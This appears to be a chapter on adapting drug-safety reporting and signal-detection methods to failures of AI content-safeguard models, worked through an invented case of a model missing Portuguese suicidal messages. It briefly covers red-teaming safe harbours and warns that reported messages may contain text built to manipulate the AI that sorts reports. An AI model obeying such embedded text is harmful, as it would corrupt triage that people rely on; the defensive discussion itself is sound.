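If ignorance is the most common reason for not reporting, training should help, and it does for a while. Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, pooled five randomised trials with doctors and pharmacists. The odds of reporting were 4.74 times as high with training (95% interval 2.46 to 9.12).

The size of the benefit varied widely between trials. The reviewers estimated that 93% of the variation between results went beyond chance (I² = 93%), so the average is a poor guide to what any particular course would achieve. Four of the five trials took place in Portugal and the fifth in Spain, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

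Workshops had the clearest effect on reporting, with an odds ratio of 6.26 (4.03 to 9.73), but the effect shrank over time. The odds ratio was 17.0 four months after the training, 4.0 after eight months and 3.1 after sixteen. Programmes that combined group sessions with printed material had an odds ratio of 5.14 (0.97 to 27.26), and telephone calls had an odds ratio of 2.59 (0.77 to 8.73). Both intervals include 1, so either method may have had no effect.

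Reports can also remain rare after a large relative increase. In one of the Portuguese trials, doctors received an hour's presentation, a reminder card and a report form. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* (Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues, 2019) shows that reports rose from 7.6 to 100.2 per 1,000 physician-years among the trained doctors, and from 11.3 to 14.5 among the others. Although this was one of the most successful trials, the trained doctors still filed only about one report each per decade.

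More reports did not always mean more informative ones. In the Spanish trial, training increased all reports by 65%, but reports in which the drug was a likely cause increased by only 13%, with an interval that included no effect (a ratio of 0.72 to 1.77). Reports of unexpected reactions, from which a regulator can learn most, doubled. Telephone calls to Portuguese doctors barely changed the total and reduced reports with a likely causal link by a quarter.

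### A seventy-fourfold effect that disappeared

Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, found a far higher odds ratio, 74.1. They randomly chose one of three Israeli hospitals for a five-month programme of posters, lectures, ward visits, text messages and online lessons. Over the whole study, staff at that hospital reported 288 reactions, compared with 48 at the other two combined.

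However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers had put paper binders for reports in the chosen hospital's wards, and 285 of its 288 reports arrived that way. All three hospitals could use the health ministry's website, where the chosen hospital filed three reports and the others filed 48. The binders may therefore explain much of the difference. But they can't have been enough on their own, because staff still had them during the nine months of follow-up, when reporting fell almost to its original level and below that of the other hospitals.

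Kronenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern in a children's division with 33 doctors and 98 nurses, who had reported nothing in the previous year. Over three months, the researchers gave them a lecture, posters, a very short form, weekly text messages and cheerful emails, some in rhyme, that passed on lessons from recent reports. Staff filed 46 reports during that time, 20 in the next six months and none in the six months after that. There was no comparison group, but a change from zero to 46 is unlikely to be due to chance.

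### Reminders, forms and people who search

Kronenfeld and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers put a yellow reporting card in every patient's chart and regularly reminded doctors to use it. Reports rose about fivefold, but they fell quickly when the spoken reminders stopped, even though the cards were still in the charts. Electronic forms probably have the same limitation, since they make reporting easier for someone who has already decided to do it.

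Written reminders do not always measurably increase reporting. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) compared 77 Swedish primary care units, whose doctors and nurses received one-page letters three times in a year, with 74 other units. According to Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues, the difference in the number of reports was not significant (p = 0.34). In an earlier Swedish trial, three emails did produce a significant difference (p = 0.037).

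The evidence for combining several measures is uncertain. Aung and colleagues cite a review that found an average increase of 9.26-fold for combined programmes and 7.19-fold for single measures. The lower limits of the 95% intervals were −2.21 and −2.73, so both results are compatible with no effect.

A hospital in Changchun, China, made reporting depend less on doctors' memories. *The effect of clinical pharmacists' intervention in adverse drug reaction reporting* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how its pharmacists began in June 2015 to search prescriptions for four medicines that doctors often gave to patients who were having a reaction, such as the allergy drug loratadine. When the pharmacists found one, they checked whether the patient had another reason to take it, asked the doctor about the case and reminded the doctor to report it. They also checked reports for missing details.

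The researchers analysed 120 months of data. Reports immediately rose by about 63 a month, from a starting level of about seven. The number of reactions in the hospital's records but not among its reports fell from about 45 a month to about one. The initial gain then shrank by 0.7 reports a month, which would have removed about three fifths of it by the end of 2019. Even so, it lasted for years, compared with months in the Israeli studies.

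The study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, so something else that changed in June 2015 could have contributed. The method also depends on doctors treating the reaction. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss early reactions without visible symptoms.

### Payment and feedback

Health professionals often ask for rewards. Pharmacists interviewed for *A qualitative study to investigate pharmacovigilance systems in Dubai hospitals* suggested monthly prizes and certificates for whoever files the most reports. García-Abeijon and colleagues consider financial incentives effective, but hospitals have often introduced them along with other measures, which makes their separate effect hard to measure. Increases in reporting have also often disappeared soon after the payments stopped. A prize for the most reports would also encourage people to send trivial ones.

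Researchers have tested feedback even less. It accounted for 5.3% of the measures in the review that Aung and colleagues cite, which would be one out of 19. Kronenfeld and colleagues included feedback in their emails, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the lecture or the text messages. The argument for feedback rests mainly on surveys, in which professionals and patients say that getting no reply to a report discourages them from sending another.

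### Who would stay silent about a safeguard model

No comparable trials have studied the users of safeguard models, so applying these findings to them is an inference. The table suggests who is most likely to have each reason.

| Reason | Most likely among | Probable form |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Volunteer moderators | They don't know which model the service uses or who maintains it |
| Lethargy | Volunteer moderators and deployers | Deleting the message solves the immediate problem |
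| Complacency | Deployers | They assume that a large company has already found the fault |
| Diffidence and insecurity | Volunteer moderators and small deployers | They suspect their own settings or the wording of their policy |
| Indifference | Large deployers | One wrong label among millions seems trivial |
| Legal fears and bad publicity | Deployers | The report could show that they failed to protect someone |
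| Ambition to publish | Researchers | A paper brings more credit than a report |
| No payment | Researchers and competitors | Testing costs money, and the maintainer gets the benefit |
| No feedback | All four groups | Nobody answered the last report |

Deployers have the most to lose by reporting. Suppose the Brazilian forum from the earlier example reports that its model missed a student's message about wanting to die. The student's family could use the report in court as evidence that the forum's protection failed. If the forum keeps using the same model, the report also shows that it knew about the weakness. If the story gets out, parents may move their children to another site, and people who want to post forbidden material learn that the filter is weak in Portuguese.

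Reporting a false block is much less risky, because at worst it shows that the forum was too cautious. People already notice false blocks more often than misses, so fear of the consequences would skew reports further toward false blocks.

Volunteer moderators have less to fear and may share the motive that Al Dweik and colleagues found in patients, the wish to protect others. However, they may lack the necessary information. A volunteer can see that a threat got through but probably can't see the model's version, threshold or score, just as a patient probably doesn't know the batch number of a drug that a nurse injected.

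Evidence from medicine is least useful for understanding what makes researchers report. The ambition to publish appears in only two of the 65 studies, probably because most doctors and pharmacists don't publish papers. But for people who study AI models, a set of failures can be the main result of a paper. For example, the malformed outputs of Llama Guard models described earlier appeared in a paper about a competing safeguard model. A paper can reach many maintainers at once, but it may come out months after the discovery, and it often gives totals instead of the individual inputs, prompts and settings a maintainer needs.

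Competitors can write excellent reports but have little reason to help. A company that finds a weakness in a rival's model may prefer to tell customers about it or choose a benchmark that exposes it. If the maintainer publishes the number of reports it receives, the company might also send many trivial ones. Reporters should therefore disclose any competing product, and the maintainer should judge their reports by whether it can reproduce the failure.

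### Protecting the people who report

Aviation offers the strongest protection. In the United States, pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. If they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database.

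Under this arrangement, pilots receive something valuable in exchange for reporting, and they report to an agency that cannot punish them. Neither feature would be easy to reproduce for safeguard models. A maintainer cannot stop a student's family from suing a forum, and only lawmakers could limit such lawsuits. If lawmakers copied the aviation rules, they would probably exclude cases in which someone was seriously harmed, which deployers fear most. A broader immunity could protect forums that had ignored repeated warnings.

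Drug reporting offers confidentiality instead. The FDA does not disclose the names of patients or of people who report voluntarily, and its MedWatch form lets reporters withhold their identity from the manufacturer. The form also includes a statement that submitting it is not an admission that the reporter caused the harm. These protections don't prevent a patient from suing a doctor, but they make the report less likely to cause the lawsuit.

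Maintainers of safeguard models could adopt similar rules without a new law, although a court order might override a promise of confidentiality. Removing the sender's name may not be enough either, because a report about a student forum in Brazil with an unusual policy could still identify its sender. A deployer might therefore trust an independent recipient that passes on only the technical details.

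For researchers, the best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and co-authors. It asks AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. It also asks for a technical safe harbour, which would prevent companies from closing researchers' accounts because of such tests. The paper argues that a company should not have "sole discretion" over who counts as acting in good faith, and criticises Meta and Anthropic for reserving that discretion to themselves.

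The technical safe harbour would matter less for open-weight models, since a researcher who has downloaded a safeguard model needs no account to run it. It would still help people who test a hosted copy. The legal commitment remains useful if a licence restricts what users may do, or if a researcher wants to publish inputs that the model fails to flag. But a maintainer's promise not to sue binds only the maintainer, so a researcher who tests the model inside someone else's chat service also needs that service's permission.

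Longpre, Appel and their co-authors also recommend that AI developers borrow from bug bounties, the payments software companies offer for reports of security holes. Bounties might persuade some researchers to report before they publish. They would do less to persuade deployers, because a few hundred dollars would not compensate a company for the risk of a lawsuit.

### Remedies that would probably carry over

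The Chinese hospital's method seems the most promising, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to report. The pharmacists looked for medicines that doctors give after a reaction, and a deployer's software could similarly look for actions that moderators take after a failure. A message that the model passed but a moderator deleted may have been a miss, and one that a moderator restored after an appeal may have been a false block. The software could save each case as a draft report, fill in the technical fields and ask the moderator only whether the message broke the policy.

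Such a search would find only failures that a person had already noticed, just as the pharmacists could find only reactions that someone had treated, so it would not replace reading a random sample of passed messages. It would help with lethargy and with volunteers' lack of technical information, but a company that fears a lawsuit could still choose not to send any of the drafts.

Training would probably help too, but volunteers come and go, and the medical results suggest that they would forget most of a single session within a year. A short reminder in the moderation tool every few months would cost less than a workshop. Since spoken reminders worked in hospitals and letters did not clearly work, a message from someone the moderators know may be more effective than an automatic notice.

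The experimental evidence that feedback encourages reporting is weak, but giving feedback takes little effort and also improves the reports, because a maintainer who replies can ask for missing details. In a useful reply, the maintainer would state whether they reproduced the failure and, later, which version corrects it. The maintainer could also give each confirmed report a permanent public reference for researchers to cite in papers, and agree with them on a publication date in advance.

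Paying for reports would require different rules than in medicine, because a doctor cannot produce drug reactions on demand, while anyone with the weights can run a safeguard model overnight and collect thousands of wrong labels. A maintainer that pays for reports should therefore pay once for each distinct weakness it can confirm, and pay more if the report includes the exact file, policy and settings.

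*A small economic inducement to stimulate increased reporting* describes a Swedish study whose design a maintainer could copy to find out whether payment affects reporting. Bäckström and Mjörndal wrote to doctors in two counties about the purpose of reporting, and offered two lottery tickets per report in only one of the counties. A maintainer could send the same invitation to all registered deployers and offer payment to a randomly chosen half. It should then compare how many new, reproducible weaknesses each half reports, and continue counting for at least a year after the payments end.

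## Sorting and checking incoming reports

If reporting becomes easier, a maintainer may receive more reports than its staff can investigate at once. Suppose ExampleGuard's maintainer receives 120 in October 2026, including the Brazilian forum's. For each one, staff acknowledge the report, check that it is complete, look for duplicates, reproduce the failure, judge its cause, rank it and assign it to someone. The invented month turns out like this:

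| Outcome | Reports | Still to check |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 120 | 120 |
| Too incomplete to check | 30 | 90 |
| Duplicates of another report | 45 | 45 |
| Disagreements about the policy | 25 | 20 |
| Reproduced failures | 20 | 0 |

Only one report in six ends as a reproduced failure, but the duplicates and some of the incomplete reports may also describe real failures. Of the 45 distinct cases that staff could check, 20 (44%) were failures. The example leaves out outputs that staff could not reproduce, and a real month would include some.

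### Acknowledging a report

Drug companies count their deadlines from "day zero". Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, this is the day anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to establish the four elements of a valid report. The count restarts when relevant new information arrives, but not when the company corrects its own mistake. A maintainer could count deadlines the same way and send an automatic reply with a case number. In the US, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires companies to keep the same number in every follow-up report.

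The forum's report arrives on October 8, two days after the failure. The forum might instead have written to the third party that compressed the model. Under American drug law, a distributor named on a drug's label can meet its reporting duty by passing reports of serious reactions to the company that holds the approval within five calendar days. People who republish safeguard models have no such duty, but they could adopt the same limit.

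Staff should read each report on the day it arrives, in case someone is still in danger, and give it a provisional rank so that urgent reports don't wait behind trivial ones. They should leave the reporter's words unchanged and record their own view separately, as drug companies do.

### Checking completeness

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's database of drug reports, developed a completeness score called vigiGrade. A report scores lower if it lacks details such as the dose, the outcome or the time between starting the drug and the reaction. Many reports lack this information. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study of 999 reports in which only 4.4% contained enough information to judge the cause, and reports of severe reactions were no more complete than the rest.

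A complete report can also contradict itself. vigiGrade does not penalize a report in which the patient started the suspected drug after the reaction began, even though the drug could not have caused that reaction. A program could check failure reports for similar problems, such as a failure dated before the deployer installed the model, or the label "allowed" on a score of 0.7 when the threshold is 0.5. Staff should ask about a contradictory report before rejecting it, because a mismatch between the score and the label may itself be the fault.

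Staff ask specific questions about the 30 incomplete reports, starting with the cases that look most serious. They keep the reports that nobody completes, because a later report may supply the missing details. The Brazilian report already includes the full configuration, so staff ask only for the 20 test messages and their translations. The forum can share these freely because its own staff wrote them.

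### Merging duplicates

In drug safety, a duplicate is a second report of the same reaction in the same patient. If two patients get the same rash, those are two cases. Programmers use the word more loosely and often close any report of a bug they already know about. A maintainer should merge reports only when they describe the same output for the same input. Maintainers should link other reports that seem to share a weakness but keep them separate, because merging them would hide how many deployers had the problem.

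Duplicate drug reports often arise because a patient and a doctor both report a reaction, or because one person writes to both the company and the regulator. A deployer might also post the same failure on Hugging Face and GitHub. Widely shared examples would cause more trouble because many people would report the same one. Suppose 38 of October's 45 duplicates repeat one screenshot of an absurd false block that spread on social media. If staff counted each one, this would look like the model's most common failure.

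CIOMS describes software that one drug regulator uses to find duplicate reports. The software discards pairs of reports with too little in common, scores the similarity of the rest, groups the pairs that score above a threshold and picks the most representative report in each group. In an early test, it found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. Nearly all the pairs it identified were genuine duplicates. Later versions performed better, and by July 2025 the software had screened more than 30 million reports.

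A program can instantly find duplicate reports about a safeguard model if their inputs are identical, but not if reporters have reworded the inputs to protect someone's privacy. To find those duplicates, staff would have to compare the file, policy, language and date in each report. When in doubt, they should link the reports rather than merge them, because a mistaken merger can hide a separate failure, which is worse than counting the same failure twice.

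Staff search for cases like the Brazilian one and link it to a report from a newspaper in Portugal, whose comment section let through a different indirect message about suicide. The newspaper left out its policy, so its report is among the 30 incomplete ones. But it did state that it runs the original weights, which suggests that compression may not be the whole explanation.

### Reproducing the failure

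A maintainer can repeatedly run the same weights on the same input without putting anyone at risk, which is software's main advantage over medicine. Staff download the file the reporter used, confirm its hash, enter the reported policy and settings, and compare the output with the one in the report.

Of the 45 remaining cases, 20 are failures. In the other 25, the model repeats the reported output, but the policy does not clearly show that the output is wrong. Staff record these as policy gaps or unresolved disagreements, using the codes described earlier.

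How many times to repeat a test depends on how the model produces its label. If the label comes from a score based on the probability of one word, repeated runs should give almost the same score. The graphics card or the way the software groups inputs can cause small differences, which matter only when the score is near the threshold. Three runs are usually enough. The Brazilian message scores 0.21 each time.

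When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its wording may be partly random, so the same message can pass on one run and fail on the next. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The calculation is the same as for rare harms in drug trials, with runs in place of patients.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
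| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a model's answers can vary between runs, staff should not dismiss a report after one correct answer. Twenty runs would be a reasonable start, and 60 if the reported failure was serious. Twenty correct answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. In a live service the model usually judges each message once, so if it fails in a third of runs, it will miss about a third of messages like the one reported.

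Random variation also makes it harder to compare two setups. Suppose the model fails in 7 of 20 runs with a compressed file and in 2 of 20 with the original. If the files were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time. The same proportions over 100 runs each would leave little doubt that the compressed file was worse.

### How drug assessors judge cause

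Drug assessors have to infer the cause of a reaction from incomplete evidence. They ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether an illness or another drug could explain it, whether it subsided when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge), and whether it returned when the patient started again (rechallenge). Rechallenge can provide strong evidence, but doctors seldom try it after a serious reaction because it could injure the patient again.

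The WHO–UMC system, from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, sorts the answers into six categories. The last column of the table lists proposed counterparts for a suspected cause of a model's failure, such as compression.

| Category | Evidence about a drug | Comparable evidence about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it subsides on stopping, it is a specific and recognised effect, and it returns on restarting if a restart is needed | The failure disappears when staff change one factor and returns when they change it back |
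| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction subsides on stopping | The failure disappears when staff change one factor, but they have not changed it back |
| Possible | Timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the reaction | The failure recurs, but staff have not separated the possible causes |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | Changing the factor makes no difference |
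| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are examining it | Staff are waiting for a file or policy |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | The file or input no longer exists |

The Naranjo score, which researchers in Canada published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. An unknown answer scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No |
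|---|---|---|
| Have earlier conclusive reports described this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
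| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse at a higher dose or better at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the link is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting an antibiotic (2 points) that is known to cause rashes (1 point). A doctor sees the rash (1 point), finds no other explanation (2 points) and stops the drug, and the rash fades (1 point). The total is 7, or probable. If the rash returned when the patient took the drug again, the total would rise to 9, or definite.

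Aung and colleagues warn that such tools have significant limitations. For example, few patients receive a placebo or a blood test for the drug, so some questions usually score zero. A maintainer can test the possible causes directly, so it doesn't need a points system like this.

### Changing one factor at a time

Staff start from the reporter's exact setup, change one thing, run the test and change it back before trying the next.

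| Change | Likely cause if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Send the text directly to the same file, using the maintainer's own code | An integration error, such as a wrong prompt or text that the service cut short |
| Use the original weights | Compression, fine-tuning or a damaged copy |
| Reword the policy without changing its meaning | A badly written policy |
| Move the threshold, and check the effect on other messages | A wrong threshold, if the new one adds few other errors |

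If the failure persists after each of the four changes alone and after all four together, the model itself is probably at fault. The combined test matters because two faults can occur at once, and correcting only one may not stop the failure.

Staff should complete the whole list even if an early change works. In MarktHart's case, changing the number format gave the right answer even though the fault was in the prompt. Almost any change may alter the label of a message that scores close to the threshold, so staff should compare scores as well as labels and test several similar messages.

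For the Brazilian case, the staff's invented results are:

| Setup | Score of the reported message | Similar messages missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's own | 0.21 | 14 |
| Maintainer's code | 0.21 | 14 |
| Original weights | 0.27 | 11 |
| Policy translated into Portuguese | 0.23 | 14 |
| All three changes together | 0.30 | 10 |
| Messages translated into English, no other change | 0.74 | 3 |

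The forum's code is not the problem, and translating the policy barely helps. The original weights catch three more messages than the compressed ones, but three is too few to show that compression usually makes the model worse in Portuguese. If compression were as likely to help as to harm, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would catch the reworded message in the report but not the student's original, which scored 0.18. At 0.15 the model would catch both, but in a sample of 1,000 allowed Portuguese messages it would flag 190 instead of 11. Staff conclude that the model is weak at recognising indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts in Portuguese, and that compression may make this slightly worse.

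### Ranking by seriousness and expectedness

Drug law sets the shortest reporting deadlines for reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Under the American regulation in force on July 13, 2026, a company must report such a reaction as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after first receiving the information. When the information comes from a voluntary report, the company cannot wait to decide whether the drug was responsible. The European Medicines Agency's guideline also sets a 15-day limit, counted from day zero. The FDA issued the same international guideline as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026).

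A reaction is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It can also be serious if the patient needs treatment to prevent one of these. eCFR illustrates the earlier test for an unexpected reaction with a drug whose labelling mentions hepatitis. If a patient's liver tissue dies, that is still unexpected, because it is more severe than hepatitis. American companies report reactions that are not both serious and unexpected every quarter for three years after a drug's approval, and then once a year.

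No comparable scale exists for safeguard models. The following is a proposal.

| Grade | Miss | False block |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Someone died or was injured, or needed urgent help to prevent it | Someone in danger could not get help in time, or someone lost their livelihood |
| Moderate | Someone suffered distress or a small financial loss | Someone lost access to an account, or lawful content stayed hidden after an appeal |
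| Minor | A moderator removed the content before it did harm | The service restored the content quickly |

This scale would underrate failures that researchers find in tests, because a test message harms nobody. Drug regulators can place particular reactions under enhanced monitoring, and companies then prioritize those cases. A maintainer could similarly publish a short list of priority subjects, such as suicide and credible threats, and treat any reproducible miss on those subjects as serious.

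The next table lists proposed deadlines for finishing the checks and telling the reporter the result. The numbers in brackets show how many of October's 20 failures fall into each group.

| | Not in the model's documentation | Already documented |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 15 days (2) | 30 days (3) |
| Moderate or minor | 30 days (6) | Next quarterly review (9) |

Serious documented failures and less serious undocumented ones have the same deadline because the European Medicines Agency's guideline gives the corresponding drug cases similar priority for follow-up. If people are still in danger, staff should start work the same day. The 15-day limit here is for finishing an investigation, while the limit in drug law is for sending a report to the regulator.

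A vague warning does not exempt maintainers from the short deadlines. If ExampleGuard's documentation says only that "performance may vary by language", the Brazilian failure still counts as unexpected. It is also serious, because a moderator had to contact the student urgently to prevent possible injury. The report arrived on October 8, so staff must finish by October 23.

### Assigning the case

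Each failure goes to whoever can correct its cause. In the invented month, seven of the 20 failures are faults in the model and go to the maintainer's training team. Five are integration errors, which go to the deployers or the developers of the software they use. Three come from compressed copies and go to the people who made those copies. The last five come from three wrong thresholds and two badly written policies, and go to the deployers. Each case should stay open under its original number until the new owner accepts it.

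The Brazilian case goes to the training team, and the third party receives the results for its compressed copy. If ExampleGuard shares its base model with other safeguard models, their maintainers should also hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues) recommends disclosure programmes that let AI developers coordinate their response to flaws that carry over between systems.

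If staff spend five minutes checking each of the 120 reports for completeness and five minutes comparing each of the remaining 90 with earlier ones, these two steps take 17.5 hours. Reproducing 45 cases at half an hour each adds 22.5 hours, and isolating 20 faults at two hours each adds 40. The total is 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person.

### Automated sorting

Software could reduce this work, and the final version of the CIOMS report includes several examples from drug safety. In one trial, a company used OpenAI's GPT-4 to copy information from source documents into case records. The model filled in an average of 69.4 items per case, of which people had to correct 2.4, and saved about 20 minutes per case. A maintainer could use a similar tool to turn a forum thread into a structured report. However, a file hash with one wrong character is useless, so the tool should copy hashes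 directly from the source rather than generate them with a language model.

Another company began using AI translation with Portuguese reports and reduced the translation work by about 30%. Human translators still checked every result. A maintainer would need the same check for the Brazilian report, because the model's answer would look correct if the AI translated the student's indirect wish to die as a remark about tiredness.

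Software that judges whether a drug caused an adverse event is less dependable. CIOMS describes a model trained on 50,000 past cases and tested on 20,000 others. It found 90% of the causal links that medical experts had accepted, and the experts agreed with 77.8% of the links it proposed. These figures measure agreement with experts, who often disagree with one another. For safeguard models, software would be more useful for running the tests that isolate a fault, because those tests produce new evidence.

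The greatest danger is that automated sorting will discard an unusual report. *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance* (Kjoersvik and Bate, 2022) applies the term "black swan" to drug safety, meaning an unpredictable event with severe and widespread consequences that people later see as predictable. Software trained on past reports may rank the first sign of such an event low because it resembles nothing that staff previously considered important.

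Human checks help, but reviewers can miss errors. CIOMS warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, and notes that people are more likely to overlook errors when they are rare. It suggests inserting false outputs during training to keep reviewers alert. If software wrongly classifies serious cases as minor, CIOMS recommends that people review every case the software classified as minor until they understand the fault.

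Reading a random sample of rejected reports would show how often the software makes mistakes, but would probably miss any particular important report, since staff who read 5% of the rejects have only a 5% chance of seeing it. A better safeguard is to send a person every report that the software cannot match to a known type of failure, along with every report that mentions physical harm. Software can suggest an order for the rest, but only a person should close a case.

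Unlike a drug report, a report that a safeguard model missed a disallowed message usually contains that message, so an ordinary content filter on the maintainer's inbox might delete the report. The message may also contain text that manipulates AI systems, including the one sorting the reports. The maintainer should therefore accept reports unfiltered, store the reported message separately from the other fields, and have the sorting software use only those other fields to rank reports for human review.

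## Finding patterns in many reports

ExampleGuard's staff can read 120 reports a month one by one. If a dozen maintainers pooled their reports, nobody could remember them all, and a weakness that produced one or two reports a week might go unnoticed. Drug regulators search large databases for patterns using disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

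### Why regulators compare shares

Suppose a regulator has 30 reports of liver damage for one drug and 10 for another. The first drug may be more dangerous, or it may have three times as many users. The regulator can't tell which from the reports alone, because people who took the drug and stayed well don't send any. The regulator could divide the reports by sales, but *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) notes that combining figures from two sources can add new distortions.

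The share of a drug's reports that mention liver damage can be calculated from the reports alone, without knowing how many people take the drug. If the number of users doubles, reports of headaches, rashes and liver damage should all roughly double, so liver damage will make up about the same share as before. The share also stays the same if doctors lose interest in the drug and report every problem half as often. It changes when something affects one kind of report more than the others, which may be a real harm but may also be a lawsuit or a newspaper article.

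### Four counts and three measures

Suppose several maintainers have pooled 2,000 failure reports, and an analyst wants to know whether one of the models, Model X, has an unusual number about missed self-harm content in Portuguese. The analyst sorts the reports into a two-by-two table:

| | Missed self-harm content in Portuguese | Any other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
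| Other models | c = 90 | d = 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides Model X's share by the other models' share:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. For each row, it divides the reports of this failure by the reports of all other failures:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 170) / (90 / 1,710) ≈ 3.35.

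When the failure makes up a small part of both rows, the two ratios are almost the same. The 95% interval for the ROR is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

which gives about 2.15 to 5.22. The smallest of the four counts has the most influence on the width of this interval.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number that would be expected if the model and the failure were unrelated. Model X has 10% of all the reports, so it should have about 10% of the 120 reports of this failure, or 12. It has 30. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives the version of the formula that analysts commonly use:

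IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 12.5) ≈ 1.29.

An IC of 0 means that the reports match the expected number, and each additional point doubles the ratio. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* also gives an approximate lower limit for the 95% interval, called IC025:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^−0.5 − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^−1.5.

For Model X, this is about 0.68.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common thresholds, and Model X passes all of them.

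| Measure | Common threshold | Model X |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.0, with a chi-square of about 30 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | 3.35, with a lower end of 2.15 |
| IC | IC025 above 0 | 1.29, with an IC025 of 0.68 |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from those expected by chance. If there were no link, a value of 4 or more would occur less than 5% of the time.

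When a combination passes, drug safety specialists call it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". This is weaker than a full signal, because nobody has yet read the reports or checked whether the problem is new.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of measure. If the threshold is too low, staff spend their time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they find real reactions late or never. To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a drug may raise the risk of a reaction only slightly and still harm many people.

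### How shrinkage restrains small counts

Small counts can produce very large ratios. If a database is expected to contain 0.01 reports of a particular drug and reaction together, a single report makes the observed count 100 times the expected count. That report could easily be a coincidence, and many such coincidences can occur in a large database. Suling and Pigeot calculate that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions would produce 225 million two-by-two tables.

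Bayesian shrinkage addresses this by starting from the assumption that the product and the event are unrelated. A few reports move the estimate only slightly from that assumption, while hundreds of reports outweigh it. The IC formula represents this assumption by adding one half to both the observed and expected counts, as if half a report had already been observed where half was expected. With one report and 0.01 expected, the ratio falls from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. With 300 reports and 50 expected, it falls only from 6 to 5.95.

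The FDA has used a more elaborate method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker. It estimates from the whole database how widely such ratios usually vary, and pulls each uncertain ratio towards the usual range instead of adding a fixed half. Both methods remove many false alarms among rare events, but Suling and Pigeot caution that they can also hide a real problem with only a few reports.

### What a news story does to the ratio

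Now suppose a newspaper reports that Model X missed a Brazilian teenager's message. Over the next month, moderators who use the model search their old messages and send in 30 more reports of the same kind. Model X now has 60 such reports out of 230, or 26%, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to 5.2, although its weights have not changed. The new reports may all describe real misses, but moderators who use other models did not search for theirs.

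Fusaroli and colleagues found an extreme case in VigiBase, the WHO's database. Up to 1998, the database had one report linking autism to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent study claimed that the vaccine caused autism, there were 42 reports when 0.4 would have been expected. Reports linking autism to other vaccines also became disproportionate. The journal later retracted the study, but nobody can remove its effect from the reports.

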